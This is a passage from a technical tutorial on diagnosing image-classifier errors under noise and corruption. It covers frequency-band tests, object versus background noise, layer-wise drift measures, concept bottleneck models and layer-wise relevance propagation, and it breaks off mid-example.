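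They also analysed partly random noise, where an attacker chooses the worst change within a randomly chosen set of m dimensions. The factor then becomes √(d/m), so if m is a hundredth of d, the change has to be only ten times as long as an unrestricted attack. For two ImageNet networks of that period, VGG-F and VGG-19, the measured length at this setting was on average 1.04 times the prediction. The smallest m tested was a hundredth of d, so the factor of 388 for wholly random noise is based mainly on theory.

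The √d rule gives an analyst a baseline. If a disturbance causes errors at a much smaller norm than unstructured noise does, its energy must lie in directions to which the classifier is more sensitive.

### Which frequencies do the damage

One way to look for such directions is to separate the noise by coarseness. The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, while photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

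A frequency test works as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise and separate it into its frequencies.
2. Set every frequency outside one band to zero and turn the rest back into a noise pattern.
3. Rescale the pattern to a fixed norm, so that all bands are equally strong.
4. Add it to the clean pictures, record the error rate, and repeat with the next band.

The classifier is most sensitive to the bands with the highest error rates. Yin and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, along with a finer version that adds one wave pattern at a time. A normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, adding one well-chosen wave could reduce accuracy to less than 30 percent, although people could still recognise the objects.

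To find out whether frequency explains the trade-offs between corruptions, they compared versions of ResNet-50. One was trained on noisy pictures. Two others had filters in front of them, one removing fine detail and the other removing only the coarsest variation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
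|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| Fine detail removed | 70.8 | 49.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
| Coarsest variation removed | 75.0 | 39.8 | 64.6 | 49.1 |

Fog and contrast changes have most of their energy at low frequencies. The two versions that depend less on fine detail did better under noise and worse under fog and lower contrast. The version without the coarsest variation showed the reverse. These results are good evidence for the frequency explanation, because the filters change only which frequencies reach the network.

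Frequency content alone fails to explain the result of one direct test, however. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This training lowered accuracy under the most severe fog from 74.3 to 46.3 percent, although it should have raised it if only frequency content mattered. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, which contain most of the information in a photograph. Fog and random noise can also look quite different even when their frequencies match, because only fog forms connected veils. Finding a sensitive frequency band therefore doesn't show that every corruption in that band causes errors in the same way.

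#### Comparing networks with people

In a similar test, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023, *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*) had 14 people and 76 networks sort ImageNet pictures into 16 classes. They converted the pictures to greyscale and cut the contrast to 20 percent so that the noise would not cause clipping. They then added noise at four strengths in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest).

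For each frequency band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and used its width to measure the critical band, the range of frequencies in which noise interferes with recognition. The critical band was 1.0 octave wide for people. For the networks, it ranged from 2.3 octaves (a vision transformer) to 6.0 octaves (an adversarially trained ResNet-50). The networks therefore fail under coarse and fine noise that people can ignore.

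The finding that adversarial training widens the band is less certain. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast pictures even without noise, so a little noise in any band may be enough to push their accuracy below 50 percent. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, corrected for this by measuring accuracy relative to each network's accuracy on low-contrast pictures without noise. They also used more pictures and all 1,000 classes. In their measurements, the adversarially trained networks were mostly among those with the narrowest bands.

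Some researchers remove a band from the image instead of adding noise. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) lists several such tests and related ones. Removing a band tests whether the classifier needs the information in it, while adding noise tests whether a disturbance in that band misleads the classifier. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two approaches give different results in people, so a study of noise failures should add noise.

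### Noise on the object or on the background

The salt-and-pepper noise in the cockatoo picture covered both the bird and its surroundings. To find out which part of the noise mattered, an analyst can run the classifier on two new versions of the picture, one with noise only on the bird and one with noise only on the background. This requires a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the bird.

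Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected such masks for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has ten classes, such as "bird", "ship" and "truck", and marks 18 attributes, such as wings and wheels. They froze each network except for a new final layer, which they trained to output the ten classes. All the networks then classified more than 90 percent of the clean test pictures correctly.

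The researchers added Gaussian noise at seven strengths, from σ = 0.12 to σ = 0.82. They drew the noise ten times for each region and strength, and used about 5,000 test pictures, which comes to some 350,000 trials per network. Let A be the accuracy with noise on the background, B the accuracy with noise on the object, and M the average of the two. Their score is

relative foreground sensitivity = (A − B) / (2 × min(M, 1 − M))

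Suppose a network is right on 90 percent of pictures with a noisy background and on 70 percent with a noisy object. The average is 80 percent and the gap is 20 points. With that average, the gap could be at most 40 points (100 and 60 percent), so the score is 20/40 = 0.5. Dividing by the largest possible gap allows comparison between networks with different overall robustness. A negative score means that noise on the background does more harm.

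Networks were on average more sensitive to noise on the object, but for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more damage. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores, much lower than those of ordinary ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues found this surprising, since earlier work had linked reliance on the background to vulnerability to attacks. As the noise grew stronger, the scores of transformers rose, while those of ResNets stayed about the same.

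A larger region receives more noise in total, which could bias the comparison. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with noise of equal norm in both regions and got similar results. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score, did not show the same trends as the noise test on their own.

Noise on the background alone can make the label wrong even if the classifier wasn't using the background as evidence for the right class. The specks may resemble part of another object, or their effects may spread into the bird's area as the network processes the picture. Sometimes the label changes only when the noise covers both the background and the bird. The analyst can then measure how much of the margin each part of the noise removes on its own.

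### Recovering the classifier's template

Masks divide the picture into regions that a person has chosen. Classification images, a method from the study of human vision, need no such choice. The analyst adds many random noise patterns to a picture, sorts them by the answer they produced, and averages each group. With two possible answers,

classification image = average noise when the answer was 2 − average noise when the answer was 1

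Pixels that don't affect the answer average out to roughly zero. A bright pixel in the result means that extra brightness there favoured answer 2. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the result points in the direction of the weights w, so it recovers the template the classifier compares pictures with.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried the method on a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 99.2 percent accuracy. They fed it a million images of pure noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. They also used the ten averages as a classifier, giving each real digit the label of the average it matched best. This was right 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so the averages contain some of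 what the network has learned but far from all.

Part of the loss comes from the method itself. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so its weights are its templates. Those weights classified 83.8 percent of digits correctly, but the averages recovered from noise classified only 47.6 percent correctly. On ImageNet, where a network has to recognise objects in any position, templates from a million noise images were at most 0.18 percent accurate, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. ResNet-152 never output 564 of the 1,000 classes in response to the noise. Borji and Lin used 32-by-32 noise images to save computing time, but the network was trained on images 224 pixels wide, so the method might work better at full size.

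For a single failing picture, the main obstacle is the number of runs needed. Suppose that half of the noisy copies get the wrong label and that the classifier is roughly linear near the picture. The difference between the two averages is then about 1.6σ long along w, and its random error after N copies is about 2σ√(d/N) long. These are equal at N = 1.57d, or about 236,000 copies of a 224-by-224 colour picture. Drawing one noise value per colour for each 16-by-16 block cuts this to about 900 copies, but that noise is much coarser than a camera's.

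#### Networks that learn class averages

In one extreme case, theory predicts the template exactly. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on correctly labelled pictures after replacing most of the pixels with random values. They used MNIST and two similar collections, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. Networks trained with 80 percent of the pixels replaced still classified about 70 percent or more of clean test pictures correctly in all three collections.

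Their mathematical analysis shows that a very wide network approaches a simple rule. For each class, the rule subtracts the average of all classes from that class's average clean picture, multiplies the result by the test picture, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. It then chooses the class with the largest sum. The rule follows from a symmetry, because if the training pictures were pure noise, they would be interchangeable and nothing would connect any of them with its label. When a faint signal remains, the first difference between classes that emerges from thousands of pictures is the difference between their averages. The result holds for any number of layers and for many kinds of noise.

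In experiments designed to match these assumptions, the rule predicted the networks' outputs closely when at least about 90 percent of the pixels were random. With less corruption, the outputs began to differ from the predictions. All the networks were fully connected, meaning each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so they had no filters or attention.

The rule also requires class averages that differ clearly, as those of centred digits do. Borji and Lin found that matching CIFAR-10 pictures to the average picture of each class gave only 28.7 percent accuracy, so a network that followed the rule on photographs would do badly. The rule concerns noise in the training pictures, so it does not explain why a network trained on clean pictures fails on noisy ones. It is relevant to training with noise as a remedy, because too much noise may leave the network little to learn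 from except the averages. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupted both the training and the test pictures, accuracy was highest when the two levels of corruption were about equal.

### Whether texture or frequency bias explains poor robustness

Many researchers have looked for a general property of networks that would explain most of these failures. The best-known proposal, from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, is texture bias. They found that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or bark, whereas people rely on shape. Noise disrupts texture but leaves outlines mostly intact, so a network that used shape should be more robust.

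The usual test of shape bias uses pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 0.96, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the class, and these networks did better on some corruptions. Subramanian and colleagues later found that the width, centre and depth of the critical frequency band together accounted for 51 percent of the variation in shape bias across 76 networks.

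Such comparisons mix networks of different designs, so a difference in robustness may come from the design and not from the bias. To rule this out, Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that were trained on ImageNet alone and differed only in how they were trained. They measured each network's shape bias, its critical band, and its accuracy on pictures that contained only low or only high frequencies. They checked whether these measures predicted accuracy on ordinary pictures, corrupted or unusually hard pictures, and drawings and other renditions, as well as accuracy under adversarial attack.

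No single bias predicted all four. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on the corrupted and hard pictures. Across all 48 networks, a stronger shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The centre of the critical band predicted nothing, and there were many exceptions to the pattern for its width. Contrary to the frequency argument, networks that could use high frequencies tended to do better on everything except attacks. But the effect levelled off, and even the network best at using high frequencies recognised only 9 percent of pictures from them alone. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a more useful predictor, with an average correlation of 0.79 with most of the other tests.

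These results are compatible with those of Yin and colleagues, who found that a preference for low frequencies helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over many corruptions, so gains and losses may have cancelled out. Their study is also correlational, and they acknowledge that a bias may matter in combination with other properties. Still, their results are evidence against attributing a particular failure to a network's shape bias.

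In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. They object that pictures with conflicting cues force a classifier to choose between the two, and a classifier that chooses texture may still depend heavily on shape in normal pictures. They instead weakened shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, though modern training methods and designs reduced this dependence considerably. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. An analyst who has found the cause of noise errors in a classifier of everyday photographs should therefore repeat the frequency and region tests before assuming that a medical or satellite classifier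 fails for the same reason.

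## Tracing noise through the layers of the network

An analyst applies the paired protocol to each layer in turn to find where a clean run and a noisy run diverge.

### Recording two runs

1. Choose the layers to record. Most software libraries let the user attach a forward hook to a layer, a small function that copies the layer's output every time the network runs. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, attach theirs after the non-linear rule, since that rule is what lets a network form complicated class boundaries.
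2. Run the clean picture and save each layer's activations as one long list, h.
3. Run the noisy copy and save the matching list, h′.
4. Compute a distance between h and h′ for every layer.
5. Repeat with many pictures and compare the layers, keeping the pictures that lost their correct label apart from those that kept it.

The network must be in evaluation mode, because in training mode some layers behave randomly or use statistics of the other pictures in the batch. As a check, two runs of the same clean picture should give a distance of practically zero. Measuring the distance between two unrelated clean pictures at each layer also helps, because a drift of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how large drift can get at that layer.

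### Five measures of drift

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drift | ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ | The direction of the change |
| Cosine similarity | h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) | Any change in overall length |
| Rank correlation | Rank the activations in each run, then correlate the ranks | The size of each change |
| CKA | Compare the similarities among many pictures in the two runs | What happened to any one picture |
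| Lipschitz ratio | ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, for a feature z and a picture x | Whether the feature is of any use |

Rank correlation also gives each of the thousands of weak neurons the same weight as each of the few strong ones. A common supplement is the overlap between the five strongest neurons in each run, which is the number of neurons that appear in both sets divided by the number of different neurons in the two sets combined.

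CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, needs a whole set of pictures. Let X be a table of clean activations with one row per picture and Y the same table for the noisy copies, after subtracting each column's average. The simplest version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the length of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This compares how similar the pictures are to one another in the clean run with how similar they are in the noisy run. If noise adds the same numbers to every picture's activations, subtracting the averages removes the change and CKA stays at 1. The next layer's weights make no such correction, so every prediction could still be wrong.

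The Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in a feature by the change in the picture, can mislead in comparisons between corruptions. In the calibration tables of Zhang and colleagues, fog changes the pixels of ImageNet pictures about three times as much as Gaussian noise does when both are at severity 1. Yet the CLIP embeddings move about equally far (cosine 0.87 for fog and 0.86 for noise), and one of the classifiers is right on 56 percent of the foggy pictures and 54 percent of the noisy ones. The ratio would make that classifier look about three times more stable under fog, although its accuracy is only slightly higher.

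### Why drift is not yet a cause

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 1) on the clean picture, and the margin equals the second activation. The activation vector has length √10, or about 3.16.

- One noise pattern shifts the activations by (2, 0), to (5, 1). The relative drift is 2/3.16 = 0.63. The margin is still 1, and the label is right.
- Another shifts them by (0, −1.2), to (3, −0.2). The relative drift is only 1.2/3.16 = 0.38, but the margin is −0.2 and the label is wrong.

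An analyst who looked for the largest drift would investigate the harmless pattern. Cosine similarity happens to rank these two cases correctly (0.99 and 0.93), but a shift of (−4, 0) would lower it to −0.45 without changing the margin.

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, gives the general rule. For small changes,

change in margin ≈ g₁Δh₁ + g₂Δh₂ + …

where Δh is the change in each activation and g is the rate at which the margin responds to it. In the example, g is (0, 1). The terms have signs, so they can cancel: contributions of +1.0 and −0.9 come from two large changes but move the margin by only 0.1. Noise often changes activations too much for the rule to be exact, but it identifies what a drift measure leaves out, namely g.

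Shu measures cancellation by dividing the square of the summed contributions by the sum of their squares. The ratio is above 1 if the contributions reinforce each other and below 1 if they cancel. Shu applied this to a ResNet-18 that identifies pet breeds, to study how the picture's background affects the decision. Blur cut the network's accuracy from 87.6 to 25.9 percent. The neurons that favoured the predicted class and those that opposed it cancelled a larger share of each other's background signal, and the ratio fell from 0.906 to 0.619. Even so, the energy of the remaining background signal rose from 0.00351 to 0.00559. An analysis therefore needs the signed sum, not only the size of the changes or the degree of cancellation.

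The rates g also depend on which rival class the margin is measured against. In a vision transformer, Shu made one group of 384 neurons respond 10 percent less to a change of background. This increased the background's average effect on one margin and reduced it on another in the same run. A drift that lowers the margin of "cockatoo" over "American egret" may therefore be harmless to its margin over a third class.

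### Corruption in three concept bottleneck models

Zhang and colleagues carried out the most detailed of these layer comparisons, on three concept bottleneck models: DCBM (the cockatoo classifier), Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM. Each has a frozen CLIP encoder that produces an embedding of 512 numbers, followed by a concept layer and a final linear layer. DCBM takes its concepts from cut-out pieces of training pictures (2,048 of them for ImageNet), while the other two take theirs from 4,589 concept names. Before the final layer, each model standardises every concept activation by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, both measured over clean pictures.

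The images came from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of bird photos covering 200 species. The researchers applied ten corruptions, each at five severities. Four were Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, and the other six simulated sensor faults and obstructions, such as dead pixels, missing lines and dust on the lens. The table gives the ImageNet averages over all ten corruptions at severity 5.

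| | DCBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 69.8% | 75.5% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 27% | 35% | 32% |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Pictures whose top concept changed | 91% | 83% | 82% |
| Overlap of the top five concepts | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rank correlation of all concepts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

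Gaussian noise did the most harm, reducing the models' accuracy to 5 to 9 percent. It also produced the lowest average cosine similarity of any corruption, but that was still 0.59. On CUB, the top concept changed in 89 to 100 percent of images, and accuracy fell from 75–78 percent to 16–29 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption largely preserves the direction of the embedding and that the visible damage comes from reordering the concepts.

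That conclusion needs some care because the stages are measured differently. Suppose that every embedding consists of a part common to all pictures and an equally long part of its own, at right angles to the common part and to the other pictures' own parts. Two unrelated pictures would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a similarity of 0.59 would mean that little of the picture's own content had survived. Standardising the concepts subtracts the common part, which would make the same loss look much worse one stage later. In the two models with named concepts, the concept scores are also linear functions of the embedding, so any change in the scores comes from a change in the embedding.

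In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on the embeddings, without a concept layer. At severity 3 on ImageNet, this classifier lost 23.0 points of accuracy, and the three concept models lost between 22.3 and 24.7, so nearly all of the loss on ImageNet occurs even without a concept layer. On CUB, the direct classifier lost 22.3 points and the concept models lost between 26.9 and 40.7, which suggests that the concept layers add to the loss on that dataset.

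Much of the reordering is also harmless. When small patches covered 2 percent of each CIFAR-10 picture, DCBM's top concept changed in 81 percent of pictures, but its accuracy fell only from 94.8 to 93 percent.

#### Monitors that missed the change

Unlike the other two models, DCBM puts its concept scores through a softmax, so its 2,048 activations always add up to 1 and average about 0.0005. Each activation varies by only about 0.00001 from one clean picture to the next. Even at severity 5, corruption changed the length of the activation vector by less than 0.1 percent and its entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread, by less than 0.001. A monitor that tracked either number would have missed the corruption, even though the top concept changed in nine out of ten pictures.

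The cockatoo photograph shows how such small changes can matter. When the researchers switched off 7 percent of its pixels at random, DCBM again output "American egret". The activation of the top concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Because the clean spread of that concept is 0.00003, this lowered its standardised value from 4.4 to 1.6 and cut its contribution to each class score by almost two-thirds.

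Motion blur reordered the concepts of the same photograph just as visibly, but the new contributions still added up to a prediction of "cockatoo". Zhang and colleagues call reordering necessary but not sufficient for an error. The two versions of the photograph support the claim that it is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is doubtful, because a margin can turn negative while every concept keeps its rank, for example if the top concept's contribution shrinks but is still the largest.

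### Keeping the stable concepts

Zhang and colleagues measured each concept's stability by averaging the absolute change in its score over pictures, corruptions and severities. For Post-hoc CBM on CUB, whose concepts have no common scale, they divided the change by the spread of the concept's scores on clean pictures. Most concepts' scores changed little, but a minority changed two or three times as much. The researchers then removed the least stable concepts and retrained the final layer on clean pictures. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of concepts of equal size.

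| Dataset and model | Concepts kept | Gain over the full model | Gain over a random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, Label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, Post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| CUB, DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| CUB, Post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

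The gains are in percentage points of accuracy at severity 3. Random sets never beat the full model, so the benefit comes from which concepts remain, not from having fewer. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.5 points, except for Post-hoc CBM on CUB, which lost 1.6. The method also worked on a corruption not used to choose the concepts, where DCBM on CUB reached 44.1 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the full model.

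On ImageNet, though, DCBM recovered only 1.3 of the 24.7 points it had lost, so unstable concepts explain little of the failure there. They were still useful, since accuracy collapsed when the researchers held them at their clean averages without retraining the final layer.

Part of DCBM's instability comes from the size of its cut-outs. Its most stable concepts come from large, sharp cut-outs of whole objects, and its least stable ones from thin slivers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the cut-outs behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side, the typical shift rose from 0.044 to 0.106. With only 200 concepts kept, choosing the stable ones beat random choice by 4.7 points, and choosing those with the largest cut-outs would have given 2.5 points of that gain.

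The whole study used one encoder and artificial corruptions.

### Stable features in a convolutional network

Yang and colleagues looked for instability much earlier in the network. They computed the Lipschitz ratio of a trained ResNet-18's features at several depths and counted a feature as stable if its ratio was below a threshold. The share of stable features fell with depth under Gaussian noise and fog, and the other ImageNet-C corruptions gave similar results.

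Part of this fall could be due to scale. If we multiply a layer's activations by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, every prediction stays the same but the ratio becomes ten times larger. Yang and colleagues use normalised lengths, which help only to the extent that they remove these differences in scale between layers.

They then tested whether stability affects robustness. They ranked the filters of the first layer by their average ratio, set either the stable or the unstable half to zero, and trained a new linear output layer on clean pictures. The robustness gap is the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy on corrupted ones. For all 15 corruptions, the gap was smaller when they kept the stable half. This is better evidence than the count by depth because the researchers removed features instead of only observing them. But a network with a smaller gap can still be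 less accurate on noisy pictures. For example, a network that falls from 60 to 50 percent has a smaller gap than one that falls from 70 to 55. Stability alone also doesn't make a filter useful, since a filter that gave the same output for every picture would be perfectly stable.

The training method Suppress and Diversify builds on this result. In the first few passes through the training data, it finds the set of first-layer filters whose outputs are most alike for clean and corrupted pictures. It keeps the more stable half of that set and replaces the rest with altered copies of the stable ones, such as mirrored or transposed versions. Those filters then stay fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual.

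On ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9 to 34.8 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 69.2 to 68.6 percent. In eight more runs with different random seeds, ImageNet-C accuracy ranged from 34.2 to 37.6 percent, so the gain is real but its size is uncertain. Larger networks showed a similar trade-off. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 72.4, but its clean accuracy also fell, from 75.7 to 74.5 percent. But VGG19, an older convolutional network, improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of clean accuracy and suggest that stabilising the filters may suppress features that help with clean images.

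The trade-off between accuracy on corrupted and clean pictures depends on the drift measure. The ResNet-18 figures above come from selecting filters by CKA. Selecting them by the sum of absolute differences gave 36.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C but only 67.4 percent on clean pictures.

The researchers also applied the method at greater depths:

| Depth in ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
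|---|---|---|
| Not applied | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| 1 (first layer) | 68.6% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 33.0% |
| 7 | 67.7% | 32.1% |
| 9 | 66.5% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that one should intervene early, before unstable features spread. The pattern could also arise because a mirrored or transposed copy of a deeper filter may detect nothing useful, whereas a mirrored edge detector in the first layer still detects edges. At the deepest setting, clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points, more than accuracy on ImageNet-C did, so the method seems to have damaged the network in general.

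### Adding noise to one layer at a time

In a paired run, the drift at a layer depends on both the drift from earlier layers and the layer's own effect on it. To measure how sensitive the later layers are to errors at one point, an analyst can keep the image clean and add random noise to the activations of a single layer.

Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, did this with small networks that classify MNIST digits. They were interested in analogue hardware, where the neurons are physical devices with noise of their own. Their main network has three hidden layers of 20 neurons and about 94 percent accuracy. Each neuron computes a weighted sum s and outputs f(s), where f is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers added noise in two places:

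- after the sigmoid: output = f(s) + √(2D) z
- before the sigmoid: output = f(s + √(2D) z)

D is the noise intensity, and z is again a standard normal draw, separate for each neuron and picture.

With noise after the sigmoid, the first hidden layer was the most vulnerable and the last was the least. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the weights. If N neurons have independent noise of equal variance, taking a weighted sum of their outputs multiplies that variance by the sum of the squared weights, which on average is N times the mean squared weight. This factor is 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8 for the three sets of weights after the first hidden layer. Noise in the first hidden layer passes through all three sets, while noise in the last hidden layer passes through only one.

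But these factors leave out the sigmoid. Its slope is at most 1/4, so it divides the variance of small noise by at least 16. That reduces the first two factors to at most 0.83 and 1.06. Their product is less than 1, so the noise doesn't grow overall, and the weights alone don't explain the result. Correlation between errors may matter, because an error in one early neuron reaches every neuron in the next layer, and the resulting errors need not average out.

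Noise added before the sigmoid did much less harm, because the sigmoid flattens large values. For such noise at a fixed strength, the layers' order of vulnerability changed, so the first hidden layer is not always the most vulnerable, even in these networks. Larger networks with 350, 250 and 200 hidden neurons tolerated noise better. These results don't transfer directly to modern classifiers, because ReLU doesn't compress large positive values as the sigmoid does. Noise from an image also reaches a layer in patterns shaped by earlier filters, whereas the injected noise was independent for each neuron.

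### Reading the class at every layer

The logit lens shows when a vision transformer settles on a class, which drift measures and injected noise do not show. An analyst takes the class token after each layer and feeds it directly into the final classification layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a full set of class scores for every layer.

Gao and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary vision transformer with versions they had trained further on blurred or noisy pictures. On pictures corrupted at severity 4, all versions started with about the same probability for the correct class. The versions trained on the strongest corruption reached a higher probability than the others only in the middle-to-late layers. They also ranked the correct class first at an earlier layer than the ordinary network did, and this difference was clearer for blur than for noise. The ranking result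 covers only pictures for which a network ranked the correct class first at some layer, so the networks may have been compared on pictures of different difficulty.

The final classification layer was trained on the last layer's output. An earlier layer may contain the same information in a form that this classifier can't use, so a class it first predicts from a late layer may have been recoverable from an earlier one. Training a separate linear classifier for each layer, as Yang and colleagues did for parts of ResNet-18, avoids this problem.

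Gao and colleagues also measured drift near the end of the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features from a large set. The cosine similarities between clean and blurred pictures were distributed almost identically in the ordinary network and in the one trained on the strongest blur, although the blur-trained network was about ten points more accurate on blurred pictures. A network can evidently become more robust without a decrease in average drift. This evidence may be incomplete, because the comparison paired up image patches, while the classification depends on the class token.

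In Athreya and Rosen's tests, classes also became distinct late. They ran 200 CIFAR-10 pictures through a 12-layer vision transformer and grouped pictures with similar activations. For most of the network, the pictures of each class were scattered over many tiny groups. A score for how well each class grouped together stayed near its minimum of 0.05, then jumped to 0.77 in the second-to-last layer and 0.87 in the last. Under Gaussian noise, the groups in the last layer blurred somewhat and accuracy fell from 96.0 to 91.5 percent. Salt-and-pepper noise on 10 percent of the pixels made the groups overlap heavily, and accuracy fell to 62.0 percent. A measure of class separation could hardly have detected this damage in earlier layers, because the classes were barely separated there even without noise.

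### Whether early or late layers matter more

Yang et al. and Maksimov et al. found reasons to think early layers matter most, while the class readouts and the growth of instability with depth make the damage appear late. Both findings can be true of the same network.

Take a chain of three layers with one neuron each. Noise changes the first activation by 0.1, the second layer triples the change, the third multiplies it by four, and the margin equals the third activation.

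| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the activation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Change in the margin per unit of change | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first row shows a drift measure, by which the third layer looks worst. The second row shows the effect of adding equal noise to one layer at a time, by which the first layer looks most important. The calculated fall in the margin is 1.2 at every layer. Shu shows that for small changes the calculated fall is the same at every layer in any network, provided that the recorded activations include every path from the picture to the margin. It is easy to leave a path out in networks with connections that skip layers.

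So neither row shows which layer causes the errors. It is more useful to ask whether the early layers permanently lose information about the class, or pass on enough of it and the later layers use it badly. The bird pictures offer some evidence for the second possibility. DCBM gained 9.5 points from the same corrupted embeddings once it had a new final layer and fewer concepts, so the embeddings still held information that the original model did not use.

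To test whether a classifier's early layers lose the information needed to classify noisy pictures, an analyst could freeze those layers and train only the later ones on noisy pictures. If accuracy recovers, the early layers must have passed on enough information. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or the later layers may be too small to extract it. For a single wrong prediction, the analyst can instead restore the clean picture's activations at one layer and see whether the predicted label changes back.

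## Attributing a wrong prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation

Drift measures show what noise changed inside the network, but not how much each change affected the label. Attribution methods estimate this by dividing one image's score among the neurons and pixels that contributed to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and works backwards through the layers to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

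### The basic rule

Suppose neuron i has activation aᵢ and feeds neuron j in the next layer through a weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution to j is cᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and cⱼ is the total of all the contributions to j. LRP then works as follows:

1. Give the output neuron a relevance R equal to its score.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.
3. Add up the shares that each lower neuron receives: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / cⱼ) Rⱼ.
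4. Repeat until the relevance reaches the pixels.

Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) explains. A neuron with zero activation receives no relevance because it contributed nothing.

The shares cᵢⱼ/cⱼ add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the score. Bach and colleagues call this conservation. It holds exactly only if the neurons have no bias. Many neurons add this constant to their weighted sum, and it receives a share of the relevance, which the analyst must either count separately or spread over the inputs.

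Conservation alone doesn't make an attribution meaningful. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This rule conserves total relevance, but it gives every pixel the same sign as the score, which hides any evidence against the score. The basic rule instead gives an input that works against the rest of a neuron's inputs a share of the opposite sign.

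### A wrong prediction in a two-neuron network

Take a network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)
- margin = h₁ − 2h₂

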